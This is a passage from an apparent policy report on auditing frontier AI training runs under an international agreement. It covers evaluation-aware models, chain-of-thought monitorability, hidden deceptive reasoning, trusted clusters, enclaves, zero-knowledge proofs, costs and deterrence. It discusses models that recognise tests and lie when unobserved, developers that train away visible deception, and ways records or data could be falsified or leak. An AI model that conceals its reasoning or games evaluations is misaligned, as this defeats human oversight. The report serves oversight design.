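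Inspectors can use a test from Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Hobbhahn also describes. Anthropic looked for internal features that had become more active during alignment training and found that many of them related to fake or suspicious content. When it suppressed some of these features, the model mentioned evaluation less and misbehaved more. If suppressing such features made checkpoint 710 start lying again, inspectors would have good evidence that its lying had fallen at least partly because it recognised the test. They would still not know whether anyone had intended the training to have that effect.

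### Signs that fade without anyone training against them

The chain of thought can also become less informative as models improve. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, OpenAI, November 2026) used two indirect measures of how hard a model's reasoning is to monitor: how well the model solves problems without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains.

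Better pre-training increased the first measure. Models with lower perplexity, which predict text more accurately, could do more without a chain of thought, and some changes in architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase the second measure. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

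Other evidence supports this. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, collects further cases in which models that were better at predicting text were also better at working without visible reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports from tests of unreleased models that several properties monitors depend on are weakening. The effect of reinforcement learning is less certain. OpenAI found in March 2026 that models' control over their chain of thought fell quickly with more post-training, so the direction of the effect may depend on the model and the kind of training.

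This gives an honest developer a plausible defence if deceptive reasoning fades slowly over a run, or between one model and the next. The defence is poor in the example, where the rate fell to 1% over six checkpoints, about 14 hours of a 100-day run. A general gain in ability would be much slower. Inspectors can check how fast the model's ability to work without a chain of thought was growing at the time. The strongest check is a comparison run without the suspected pressure. Google did a run like this in which it hid the reasoning from the grader, and the talk of hacking stayed roughly constant.

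### Evidence of intent

Tracing a change in behaviour to particular training data does not show what the developer intended. In Goodfire's OLMo case, one cluster of training pairs favoured refusing harmful requests, yet the model learned to comply with requests of that kind. An inspector who inferred the purpose from the result would have wrongly concluded that those pairs were meant to teach compliance.

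Evidence of intent has to come mostly from what the developer knew before training. The log entry from day 70 records some of this, and forecasts could add to it. Goodfire has predicted from a preference dataset which behaviours training would strengthen or weaken, and the predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in what the model learned. Suppose the developer had forecast that the 2,000 examples would remove talk of deception from the chain of thought but leave false statements untouched. If it added the examples anyway, it could hardly claim that the concealment was accidental.

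An agreement would also have to distinguish degrees of fault. One developer might add the examples to hide the lying. Another might add them to encourage honesty, while knowing that they would probably hide the lying. A third might not know this but could have found out with a simple test. The accidental exposures of reasoning at Anthropic and OpenAI are closer to the third case than to the first.

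Intent can also exist without causation. The developer might have added the examples to hide the lying, even though the repaired grader would have ended it anyway. The four-branch experiment would then show that the examples had no effect, but the attempt would still be a reason to distrust the developer.

### Combining the evidence

Inspectors will rarely have one decisive result, but they can use Bayes' rule to combine several weaker ones. The rule multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by how many times likelier each new piece of evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. All the inputs below are invented.

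Before looking at the record, inspectors think there is a 10% chance that the developer trained against the trigger, so the odds are 1 to 9. They then see the score fall. Suppose such a fall has a probability of 90% if the developer trained against the trigger and 30% if it didn't, since honest repairs also lower scores. The fall is three times likelier under the first hypothesis:

1/9 × 0.90/0.30 = 1/3

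Odds of 1 to 3 are a probability of 25%. Next the inspectors find data that resemble the trigger. Suppose 60% of developers who train against the trigger have such data at that point in the run, compared with 2% of those who don't, so that the data are 30 times likelier under the first hypothesis:

1/3 × 0.60/0.02 = 10

Odds of 10 to 1 are a probability of about 91%.

The result depends heavily on the 2% figure. If 20% of honest developers have examples of candid reasoning in their training data, the ratio falls from 30 to 3 and the final probability from 91% to 50%. Inspectors can estimate this figure by searching other parts of the record and the records of other developers. They should do so before they calculate anything, because they could easily persuade themselves that incriminating data are rare.

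The calculation also assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent under each hypothesis. They probably aren't, because honesty examples can lower the score in an honest run too. Suppose the score falls in 90% of the honest runs that contain such examples, but in 30% of honest runs overall. Then 6% of the honest runs where the score falls contain such examples (0.02 × 0.90/0.30), instead of 2%. The ratio is 10 instead of 30, and the final probability is 77%.

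The result of a rerun changes the odds in the same way. Suppose the repaired grader alone lowers the rate of lying to 1%, and inspectors judge this result 20 times as likely after a real repair as after a cover-up. The original odds of 10 to 1 in favour of a cover-up become 1 to 2, and its probability falls from 91% to 33%.

### How much proof each response needs

Whether 33% or 91% is enough depends on what the international body wants to do. If p is the probability that the developer trained against the trigger, acting costs less on average than not acting when:

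p > cost of acting wrongly / (cost of acting wrongly + cost of wrongly failing to act)

A closer inspection needs the least evidence because it takes only some staff time and computing, and it may help to clear an innocent developer. If a needless inspection does 1/99 as much harm as a missed cover-up, an inspection is justified once the probability of a cover-up exceeds 1%. The fall in the score would justify an inspection even without any suspicious data. So would the 10% prior alone, which suggests that the body should also inspect some developers at random.

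A halt would be much more damaging, but so might letting a misaligned model continue. If missing a cover-up is nine times as bad as halting an honest developer, a halt is justified when the probability of a cover-up is above 10%, and the 25% from the fall alone would be enough. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Governments will disagree about this ratio, and they should settle it before a particular company is under suspicion.

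The model lied in 20% of the test situations at checkpoint 700, so the trigger had already been met. It seems reasonable for the halt to continue until the developer shows that the misalignment is gone, since the developer is in the best position to run the branches that would show it. Inspectors would not need to prove intent, because a model that conceals its aims is just as dangerous when its developer made it that way by accident. But if the cause is spread over hundreds of environments, even an honest developer may be unable to identify it, and the body would have to accept strong results on unseen tests instead.

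A penalty should require much stronger proof, just as criminal courts require more than civil ones. If punishing an innocent developer is 19 times as bad as letting a guilty one go, the threshold is 95%. A probability of 91% falls below this, and would mean that about one in eleven developers facing such evidence was innocent. The 91% is also only the probability that the developer trained against the trigger, which could have happened by accident. If inspectors are 80% sure that any such training was deliberate, the probability of deliberate training against the trigger is 0.91 × 0.80, or about 73%.

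## Keeping deposited models and data confidential

To estimate the chance of a cover-up, inspectors have to run the developer's model, read its training data and ask why staff changed the reward functions. A developer has good reason to refuse, because anyone who copied the weights in the example could run a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, without paying for its training.

### What could leak

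The record also contains the developer's training methods, which competitors could use in their own models. The data may include licensed books, or personal information that the developer has no right to pass on. Inspectors also need to keep their trigger tests secret, because a developer that learns the tests can train on them.

Apollo Research distinguishes diffuse secrets, which are valuable only in bulk, from concentrated ones, which fit into a few sentences. Training data is diffuse, and so are raw chains of thought, because a competitor would need many of them to train a model to imitate them. Weights are also diffuse, since a small piece of a model is useless. Concentrated secrets include algorithmic details, the model's architecture and the source of its reinforcement learning data.

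Network controls protect only diffuse secrets, such as model weights. Suppose inspectors work on the developer's computers, and the outgoing connection carries 1,000 bytes a second. Copying the 2 terabytes of weights would take about 63 years, but sending a 200-character description of a new training method would take a fifth of a second. An inspector could also memorize the description. Apollo notes that the usual protection for concentrated secrets like this is a non-disclosure agreement.

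The limit also has to be low enough for the size of the secret it protects. At 1,000 bytes a second, 86 megabytes could leave in a day, which is about ten times the size of the text in the 2,000 examples of candid reasoning.

### Transparency and security

Harack and colleagues describe a tradeoff between transparency and security in arms control. A state has to reveal information to show that it is complying, and its rivals may use that information against it. Inspectors who visit a base to count nuclear weapons also learn about its weak points. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would expose his security apparatus. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, in part because inspectors would have had to see biotechnology companies' trade secrets.

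The tradeoff is worst when the information is very sensitive, when a check reveals more than it needs to, and when rivals could not have learned the same things by spying. The first two conditions apply to a training record. Inspectors want to know whether the developer trained against the trigger, but a full copy of the record would also show them how to build the model. Nobody can make the weights less sensitive, so the methods below are meant to make the checks reveal less.

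### Checking files in a trusted cluster

In Shavit's trusted cluster, inspectors never see the files at all. Applied to the example, the procedure would have five steps:

1. The developer deposits hashes during training. It may also disclose a few basic facts, such as the distance between neighbouring checkpoints, to help inspectors decide what to examine.
2. The inspectors choose the ten segments between checkpoints 700 and 710. They still have only the hashes.
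3. The developer loads the files into the isolated cluster, which confirms that they match the hashes.
4. The cluster runs the agreed checks, such as replaying the segments and giving the deception test to both checkpoints.
5. The cluster reports only "passed" or "failed". A failure leads to an investigation.

The inspectors have to trust that the cluster calculated the result correctly, and the developer has to trust that it leaked nothing. To protect the developer, the cluster has no permanent storage. A neutral third party could run it, or the two sides could oversee it together. Shavit suggests a separate cluster for each type of training chip, to avoid compatibility problems.

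Harack and colleagues develop this into a proposal for a data centre in a neutral country, where nothing enters or leaves unless both sides agree. Couriers could bring the encrypted files and the keys separately, with each key locked to a single machine. Since the host country could seize the building, each side might reserve the right to erase everything in it.

Letting developers erase their files in response to a security alert is dangerous for a halt rule, because a developer that expected to fail the deception test could erase its files halfway through and blame an alert. The cluster should therefore work only on copies, with the encrypted originals stored elsewhere.

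Checking the computers is harder than guarding the building. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and every known way of mapping them all destroys the chip. Nobody can prove that the chips they destroyed were identical to the ones they kept, so neither side can rule out a hidden back door. A possible solution is to enclose the untrusted chips in simpler hardware that both sides can inspect and that controls what data gets out. Simple parts are slow, but this matters little when the only output is a short result.

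Information can also escape by unintended routes. Harack and colleagues mention that someone could hide data in the last digits of timestamps or other numbers that look like noise. Measuring a chip's power use 1,000 times a second can reveal data even when the chip encrypts its memory. Cutting the building off completely would close some of these routes, but then inspectors outside could not easily tell whether someone had tampered with the equipment.

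Harack and colleagues think construction could start immediately, but list security problems with no publicly known solution. In 2025 they knew of no civilian AI data centre that experts believed could withstand a serious attack by a capable state. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". A halt agreement signed soon would probably have to begin without it.

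### What the results reveal

Each pass-or-fail result carries one bit of information, so a thousand results carry enough for a sentence of 125 characters. An inspector could steal a training method through a long series of checks that look like compliance tests, each testing one guess about the settings. The developer can prevent this by reading the inspectors' programs before they run.

But if those programs include the trigger tests, the developer learns the questions. The two sides can avoid this by sharing the program and keeping only the questions secret. The developer can then see that the program presents 500 situations, counts the lies and reports the total. The total is between 0 and 500, so it carries at most 9 bits, whatever the questions are. Harack and colleagues add that each side could run its own tests on the other's hidden material inside the cluster, for example to check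 that the questions are about deception.

The parts of an audit differ in how much they have to reveal:

| Task | What a person has to see | Smallest useful result |
|---|---|---|
| Matching files to their hashes | Nothing | Match or no match |
| Replaying a segment | Nothing | Pass or fail |
| Running the trigger test | Nothing, if software can grade the answers | The number of lies |
| Searching data and rollouts | The items that software flags | A judgement on each finding |
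| Reviewing the decision log | Most of the text | A judgement on what the developer knew |

The last two tasks are the difficult ones. In Anthropic's test with planted saboteurs, a researcher found some of the saboteurs only by reading individual transcripts, and a cluster that returns only "passed" or "failed" cannot replace that reading.

### Human readers

Operators can wipe a computer's memory after an audit, but they can't make human assessors forget what they saw. Harack and colleagues suggest letting assessors work inside the neutral data centre and send out one bit per judgement, perhaps using a flag visible from outside. Afterwards, the assessors might accept a ban of several years on working for any government or leading AI company. In the most extreme version, assessors would live in isolation for years, which seems unworkable in most cases even to Harack and colleagues.

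Outsiders sometimes see valuable secrets without leaking them. Microsoft and Huawei let governments examine source code in tightly controlled rooms. Apollo Research points to financial auditors, chip factories that handle competing customers' designs, and security firms with access to critical code. These arrangements depend heavily on contracts and reputation. A contract offers little protection if an inspector goes home to a rival state and describes a new training method, because the developer would have nobody to sue.

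Very few people, preferably citizens of neutral states, should therefore be able to read the reward functions and the decision log. Apollo expects developers to be more willing to share the log, possibly with parts redacted, than the training data. If the developer had hashed each log entry separately, inspectors could see which entries it had left out.

An AI system could do some of the reading, and operators could then erase the system. Scher and Thiergart think a mutually trusted AI could check complex claims without revealing the evidence, though this depends on favourable technical developments. The two sides would first have to agree on a model, and the suspect developer may have built one of the best candidates.

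### Secure enclaves

An enclave is a protected part of a processor that encrypts data while the chip works on it, so that even the chip's owner cannot read it. The chip uses a built-in key to sign a statement of what code it is running. Inspectors could then test the model on the developer's computers without seeing the weights or revealing their questions to the developer.

The main advantage is speed. Harack and colleagues report that NVIDIA advertised its Blackwell chips as able to do this across large clusters at close to normal speed. No other method that hides the data from both sides comes close to that speed for a model with a trillion parameters.

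Enclaves require both sides to trust the chip's maker. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proposal for proving which model answered a user, objects that they move trust to the vendor's master keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as power use. NVIDIA is an American company, so a Chinese inspector would have to believe that the U.S. government had not obtained its keys. Developers that train on Google's or Amazon's chips would also need a different system.

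It also matters who physically holds the chips. According to Harack and colleagues, NVIDIA did not design the enclaves in its Hopper chips to resist sophisticated physical attacks. A developer that kept the chips in its own building could try to break into them to read the secret tests or forge a result. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. Enclaves give stronger assurance inside a jointly guarded cluster, where cameras and inspectors make physical attacks difficult. The enclaves would limit the damage if that physical security failed.

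### Zero-knowledge proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs hide the data without requiring a trusted chip or building. In *zkLLMPoT*, the developer commits to a checkpoint before receiving the test, then returns the score with a proof that the committed weights produced it. For a 13-billion-parameter model and a 512-token text, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second.

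In 2025, Harack and colleagues judged such proofs impractical at scale, but the proofs have since become much faster. *Sable* (2026), which presents another proof system, reports that zkLLM (2024) needed 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter per token, while FlashProve (2026) needs 0.56 on a newer chip. Xia and colleagues list a commercial system that handles 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters, which is about the same rate as FlashProve.

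Suppose that rate held for the example, with all trillion parameters active and 500 test conversations of 1,000 tokens each:

10¹² parameters × 500,000 tokens × 0.56 × 10⁻¹² seconds = 280,000 seconds

That is a little over three days on one chip. At zkLLM's rate it would have taken 175 days. With 100 chips, the developer could prove the scores of all 100 stored checkpoints in about three days. Proving a test score is therefore becoming practical, but proving the training itself is still slow. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports proving times of 17 to 31 seconds for each training step, even when the training changes only a small add-on to the model.

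Some of the fastest methods do not keep the weights fully secret. *Sable* is about as fast as FlashProve on a model with 32 billion parameters, but does not yet hide the weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol that commits to a whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, on a model for which zkLLM needed 388 seconds to produce a proof. The protocol relies on weaker assumptions than standard cryptography, and every proof includes some of the model's weights, so a developer could not safely use it to answer thousands of test questions.

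Even a fully secret proof has drawbacks for a halt rule. In *zkLLMPoT* the developer sees the test questions, so inspectors can use each set only once. They could, however, give the same 500 situations to every checkpoint the developer had already committed to, because the developer could no longer change those checkpoints. *zkLLMPoT* also makes public the model's architecture, which may be one of the developer's concentrated secrets.

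Converting the model to whole-number arithmetic creates another problem. When the converted model's answer differs from the original's, an honest developer cannot produce a proof for the original's answer. Song shows that these failures leak information because they depend on the hidden activations, so somebody who asks enough questions can learn from the pattern of failures.

Song's own design avoids the conversion by checking random parts of the real calculation. It also hides the number of layers and other architectural details. But the design is meant to catch companies that secretly serve a cheaper model, and its default settings accept an answer even if the company has replaced just under half of the words. On a deception test, the lie may be a single sentence. Lowering that limit to 10% would make proofs take about 6.6 times as much computation and still leave room to edit out a short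 lie.

### Scans run by the developer

The simplest way to keep data secret is to leave it with the developer. Apollo Research suggests that inspectors write instructions for a grading model, for example to flag signs that the model being trained was gaming its training. The developer would run the grader on its own data and return only the scores. Apollo expects inspectors would need to see some raw data to write good instructions, but the developer could show them only the highest-scoring items and those on which graders disagreed most.

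The developer could report false scores. Inspectors could make it commit to the full list of scores and then recheck 100 random items in a trusted cluster. If 5% of the scores were false, inspectors would have a 99.4% chance of catching at least one. But if the developer had falsified only the 100 most incriminating scores out of a million, the chance would be about 1%. This kind of scan suits early cooperation with a developer that has no reason to cheat, but in a dispute, inspectors should run the search themselves.

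### The danger of a central store

An international body that held the weights of every frontier model would be a prime target for theft. Some of the deposited checkpoints might also be more dangerous than the released models. Checkpoints saved before safety training would probably refuse fewer harmful requests, and some, like checkpoint 700, would have failed a deception test.

Suppose 20 developers have one model each, and each model has a 5% chance per year of being stolen from its developer. Without a central store, thieves would steal one model a year on average. If the body's store has a 2% chance per year of a break-in, the average rises only to about 1.4, but the chance of losing all 20 models at once rises from practically zero to 2%. Defenders of the scheme have four main replies, and each makes the later audit harder in some way.

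The developer could **deposit only hashes** of its files, so a thief who broke into the store would get nothing of value. The weights would leave the developer only for an audit, and only for a few days. But the developer could still destroy its files before the audit, so hashes alone are too weak for the most important files.

The body holds encrypted files, and the key is split among five key-holders, any three of whom can open the files. If a spy has a 5% chance of stealing each share, independently of the others, the chance of stealing at least three is about 0.12%. An audit can still go ahead without the developer's consent. Each key-holder can encrypt its share so that only a machine in the trusted cluster can read it, and then no person ever has the whole key.

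The calculation is too optimistic if all five holders use the same software, or if three governments secretly agree to open a rival's model. A thief could also keep the encrypted files until somebody breaks the encryption. Harack and colleagues expect that some current algorithms will have to be replaced because of quantum computers. The body could re-encrypt its own copies, but not the stolen ones.

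Harack and colleagues also describe a lock that needs two keys, one held by the developer and one by the inspectors. It would be a poor way to store evidence, because the developer could block an audit by withholding its key, but it might work well for the finished model. If the hardware reliably encrypted checkpoint 1,000 with both keys as soon as training ended, the developer could not use the model until it passed the trigger tests and the inspectors released their key.

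**Each developer's files could stay in its own country under an international seal.** The vault would have international cameras and seals that show any tampering. This adds little risk of theft by the home government, which could already seize the weights from the developer. But that government could also refuse to admit inspectors, or destroy the files. A broken seal would show that somebody had opened the vault, but it wouldn't recover the contents, and Harack and colleagues warn that seals are very hard to make secure against a determined state. As with missing files, the penalty for such violations would have to be at least as severe as a halt.

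The body could **delay the deposit** by collecting hashes immediately and the files a year later. Apollo Research makes a similar proposal, that developers and assessors practise on old training runs, because a leak would do less commercial harm. But if inspectors cannot examine checkpoint 700 until a year after day 70, the model may have been in use for most of that time. The developer could also lose the file during that year. A delay makes more sense for training methods, which lose value as competitors catch up. It gives less protection against misuse of the weights, because a model that can help with cyberattacks can still do so a year later.

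The body can also store each developer's encrypted files in a different neutral country, with separate staff and key-holders, so that a break-in would expose at most one developer's files. If each of the 20 sites had the same 2% annual risk, thieves would still break into an average of 0.4 sites a year, but they would have to break into all 20 to get everything, and they would still need the keys to each site's files.

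## What deposit and audits would cost

Developers will compare the cost of vaults, isolated clusters and outside readers with what they already spend on training. Nobody has run such a scheme, so the budget below estimates the cost for the hypothetical 100-day run with 1,000 checkpoints. Most of its inputs are assumptions that a reader can change.

### The training run itself

Shavit projects that training a model with 1 trillion parameters would take 1.47 million chip-days on H100s running at their peak rate. If this figure covers the whole run and the chips reach 40% of their peak, the run needs about 3.7 million chip-days, or 37,000 chips for 100 days.

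Figures in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, imply a rough price per chip-hour. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while its capacity grew from the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s to 1.7 million. At an average of about 1 million, that is roughly $1.80 per chip-hour. Prices rose by about 30% in 2026, so $2.50 is a reasonable round figure.

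At that price the run costs about $220 million. One day of training is ten segments, or 1% of the run, and costs $2.2 million. The total is consistent with a chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which puts the most expensive run up to July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4. Doubling the price of chip time would double the cost of both the run and the replays, so replays would remain the same share of the bill.

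### Storage

The weights of a model with 1 trillion parameters fill 2 terabytes at 2 bytes per parameter. Training software commonly also stores three 4-byte values per parameter: a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. A checkpoint from which training can resume therefore takes 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes, and 1,000 of them take 14 petabytes.

The cost estimates here use $20 per terabyte per month for storage that inspectors can read immediately, and $1 for archival storage that takes hours to retrieve. Large cloud companies listed roughly these prices in 2025.

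| What the body keeps | Size | Ready access, per year | Archive, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 full checkpoints | 14 PB | $3.4 million | $168,000 |
| Weights only, all 1,000 | 2 PB | $480,000 | $24,000 |
| Every tenth full checkpoint | 1.4 PB | $336,000 | $17,000 |

Keeping only every tenth checkpoint saves about $3 million a year, but the saving doesn't seem worthwhile, because replaying in blocks of ten makes a short stretch of false segments much harder to catch. Archiving the other 900 checkpoints would cost about $150,000 a year, far less than the extra replays needed to restore the same chance of detection. The developer would have to send the body 14 terabytes every 2.4 hours, or 1.6 gigabytes a second, which a large data centre can manage.

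Text takes up little space compared with checkpoints. If reinforcement learning produces 100,000 rollouts of 20,000 tokens in each of the last 400 segments, the total is 800 billion tokens, or about 3 terabytes at 4 bytes per token. Even if every rollout ran to a million tokens, the text would fill only 160 terabytes, the size of about 11 checkpoints. Allowing 200 terabytes for rollouts, training data, environments and logs adds $48,000 a year. Screenshots or video could make this cost much higher.

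### Replays, cheaper tests and pauses

Replaying every segment would cost as much as the original run. As Choi and colleagues point out, a government that did this for everyone would need to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined. The cost of replaying a random sample depends on how small a falsification inspectors want to catch:

| Segments replayed | Computing cost | Chance of catching a false segment if 10 are false | If only 1 is false |
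|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2.2 million | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | $11 million | 40% | 5% |
| 100 | $22 million | 65% | 10% |
| 260 | $57 million | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | $220 million | 100% | 100% |

The memorisation tests are much cheaper. Choi and colleagues report that they use 1.3% of training compute, and at that rate testing the whole run would cost $2.9 million. Shavit recommends looking for more tests like these, which inspectors could run widely, following up with replays only when something looks wrong.

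If the agreement requires training to be exactly repeatable for replay, the original training will be slower and cost more. Xia and colleagues measured a slowdown of 13% to 50%, which would add $29 million to $110 million here. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give a slowdown of 1.6% to 8.2%, which would add $3.5 million to $18 million.

Memory snapshots, which help inspectors find undeclared runs, also slow training. If each of the 37,000 chips pauses for a snapshot every ten days on average, there will be about 3,700 pauses a day. If all the other chips wait each time, pauses of a tenth of a second would lose the run 0.4% of its time, worth $0.9 million. Copying a chip's entire memory might take roughly two seconds, which would raise the loss to 8.5%, or $19 million, so the firmware should copy only the weights. Shavit also considers having a trusted server order fewer, coordinated snapshots,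 but the developer might then swap the weights before the order reached the chips.

### A trusted cluster

Inspectors need an isolated cluster with the same kind of chips the developer uses. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts of capacity powered the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, so one gigawatt supports about 900,000. That works out to about $42,000 per H100 equivalent to build and $1,000 a year to run.

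A cluster of 4,000 chips would cost $170 million to build. Spread over five years, that is $38 million a year including running costs. This estimate is probably too low, since a small site lacks economies of scale and needs unusually strong security. If one developer paid for it alone, it would add 17% to the cost of the run.

If 20 developers instead shared three such clusters, one for each major type of chip, each developer would pay $5.7 million a year. If the clusters were always busy, each developer's share would be enough to run the cheaper tests on one whole training run and replay about 45 segments.

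### Reading the record

The best measured cost of this kind of analysis comes from METR, which used roughly $400,000 in model credits on about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, or about $300 per transcript. Three investigators also worked at OpenAI for six days, instead of the two days initially planned. At $300,000 per person per year, including overheads, their combined 18 days on site would cost about $23,000. These figures exclude the time of nine OpenAI researchers with whom the investigators spoke in some depth.

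METR paid $300 per transcript. If its transcripts averaged 5 million tokens, that is about $60 per million tokens, including repeated readings and the agents' own reasoning. At that rate, analysing the 20 billion tokens in the ten disputed segments would cost about $1.2 million. Applying the $300 price to each of the segments' 1 million rollouts would give $300 million, more than the cost of the run itself, but that is too high because METR's transcripts were much longer. Even at the per-token rate, analysing all 40 million rollouts would cost about $49 million, so inspectors should save close reading for the parts of the record that simpler searches have flagged.

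Processing speed can also constrain an audit. OpenAI first let METR process 40 million tokens a minute and later raised the limit to 400 million. A single pass through 800 billion tokens would take two weeks at the first rate and 33 hours at the second.

People then have to check what the search finds. At the 5% false-alarm rate that Hall and Thompson tested, the ten segments would produce about 50,000 false alarms. Spending five minutes on each would take 4,200 hours, or more than two years of one person's work. Checking the false alarms from all 40 million rollouts in the same way would take over 90 person-years and cost $28 million.

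A team of ten, costing $3 million a year, could plausibly handle the ten segments, run the checkpoint tests and read the decision log. Computing for the checkpoint tests would cost less than $1,000, even with the chips running at a tenth of their peak rate, because giving each of 100 checkpoints 500 situations of 1,000 tokens takes only about 10²⁰ operations.

### The total

| Item | First-year cost |
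|---|---|
| Ready-access storage for all checkpoints | $3.4 million |
| Storage for data, rollouts and logs | $0.05 million |
| Short pauses for snapshots | $0.9 million |
| Share of trusted clusters, including tests and 45 replays | $5.7 million |
| AI search of the ten disputed segments | $1.2 million |
| Ten staff | $3.0 million |
| Total | about $14 million |

This is 6.5% of the cost of the run. The largest item is the share of the clusters, but requiring exact repeatability could easily cost more than everything else combined. Xia and colleagues' lowest figure for this would bring the total to $43 million, or about 20% of the run's cost.

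Shavit notes that developers would accept a 1% overhead on each dollar of training compute much more readily than a 20% overhead. The basic scheme's overhead falls between those two figures, and exact replay could raise it to 20%. The history of arms control gives another reason for limiting how strict the audits are, since the strictest possible checks may make states less likely to comply.

The percentage also depends on what counts as training. Epoch AI estimates that about $500 million of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models. If the developer in the example has the same ratio, $14 million is about 0.65% of its research computing spending. But if the agreement also requires full records of every experiment, the cost will rise too. Shavit expects storage, pauses and verification to grow roughly in proportion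 to all the computing a developer uses.

### Covering only post-training

Apollo Research's proposed assessments focus on post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pre-training. If post-training makes up the last 400 segments of the example, covering only those segments would reduce storage to 5.6 petabytes and save $2 million a year. Exact repeatability would cost $12 million to $44 million instead of $29 million to $110 million, because the developer could train at full speed until checkpoint 600.

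Recording only post-training would not change the cost of staff or of searching the rollouts, since the disputed segments are in post-training. The body could build clusters two-fifths the size, but replaying the ten segments would then take 23 days instead of nine. The record would still need a full copy of the last pre-trained checkpoint as its starting point, and inspectors could not trace habits the model had learned from earlier models' text during pre-training.

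### Delay

Testing a finished model delays its release. Apollo Research expects audits of training to avoid this delay because assessors can work while the run continues. At first, it would not tie the audits to the release schedule, because most of their early value lies in learning how to do them.

The example supports this for routine work. The score falls on day 71, and a cluster of 4,000 chips can replay the ten segments by day 80, well before the run ends. A cluster of 1,000 chips would finish around day 108 and could delay the release by a week.

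A serious dispute would take much longer. The twelve reruns that test whether the 2,000 examples caused the fall need as much computing as 12 days of the original run, which would take a cluster of 4,000 chips 110 days. Leaving the developer's own chips idle for that time would cost $240 million, more than the whole run. The developer would presumably use them for other work, but it would still lose almost four months to its competitors. Running the experiment under supervision on the developer's own 37,000 chips would be better, because it would take 12 days and cost about $26 million.

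### Chip inspectors

Finding undeclared training runs needs a separate budget, because inspectors have to check chips everywhere. Shavit estimated in 2023 that this would take about 232 inspectors worldwide, slightly fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate assumes that:

- the world has 10 million AI chips, more than five times the stock in 2022, each three times as fast as an H100;
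- each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average;
- inspectors want a 90% chance of detecting a run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end;
- this requires 232,000 chip inspections a year, and one inspector can do 1,000, especially if owners bring the chips to a central site.

The result depends more on the world's total computing capacity than on the number of chips, because faster chips let a developer finish the same run with fewer of them. Shavit's 10 million fast chips equal 30 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the total capacity companies had sold tripled during 2025 to the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, so about 13 million were added that year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, companies would add about 33 million in 2026, bringing the total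 to about 53 million.

Shavit's method then gives about 410 inspectors, costing $123 million a year. The 53 million is in H100-equivalents, and treating it as a count of physical chips would wrongly triple both figures. For example, *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's chips in one quarter, each worth about 2.5 H100s.

If additions keep growing at the same rate, the number of inspectors needed will pass 1,000 by the end of 2027. But a run of 10²⁵ operations is now small. For a run about 13 times larger, the size of the example, 32 inspectors would be enough in 2026.

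### Who would pay

Developers would bear the costs that arise in their own data centres, such as those of pauses and slower training. They might also save a little, since catching a broken grader three days earlier would save $6.6 million of training in the example. Apollo Research doubt this will persuade many developers, because they already look hard for faults that make their models less capable and know their own systems better than any outsider.

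The clusters and inspectors need shared funding. A levy on computing would make the largest developers pay most, and its revenue would grow with the number of chips to inspect. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a levy of one per cent would raise about $400 million a year from Anthropic alone. The three clusters and 410 inspectors would cost about $240 million.

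The body should also pay for its own analysis. METR took no fee from OpenAI, but it accepted the $400,000 in credits for free and had to ask OpenAI for higher usage limits. That worked with a cooperative company, but in a dispute, a developer that supplied the credits could slow the investigation by leaving the limit at 40 million tokens a minute.

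## Inspection rights, penalties and missing records

Trusted clusters and inspectors do the most good if developers expect inspectors to catch cheating and so never try it. Whether that expectation would deter a developer depends on what it could gain by cheating and what it would lose if caught.

### When the prospect of an audit deters

A developer that cares only about money will not train against the trigger if:

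chance of audit × chance that evidence survives and inspectors recognise it × penalty > gain

Suppose avoiding a halt is worth $1 billion to the developer in the example, mostly because it can release its model months earlier. The international body audits 20% of training runs in depth, and each of these audits has a 50% chance of exposing cheating. The overall chance of discovery is 10%, so the penalty must exceed $10 billion to deter cheating, about 45 times the cost of the run.

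The 50% is the chance that the evidence survives multiplied by the chance that inspectors recognise it. If the evidence survives 80% of the time, inspectors have to recognise it in 62.5% of those cases, which may be optimistic. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training merely taught models to game the companies' benchmarks. The evidence also has to meet the higher standard of proof for penalties.

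The table shows the penalty needed to deter a developer with $1 billion to gain.

| Chance of audit | 10% chance that the audit exposes the cheat | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $200 billion | $40 billion | $22 billion |
| 20% | $50 billion | $10 billion | $5.6 billion |
| 100% | $10 billion | $2 billion | $1.1 billion |

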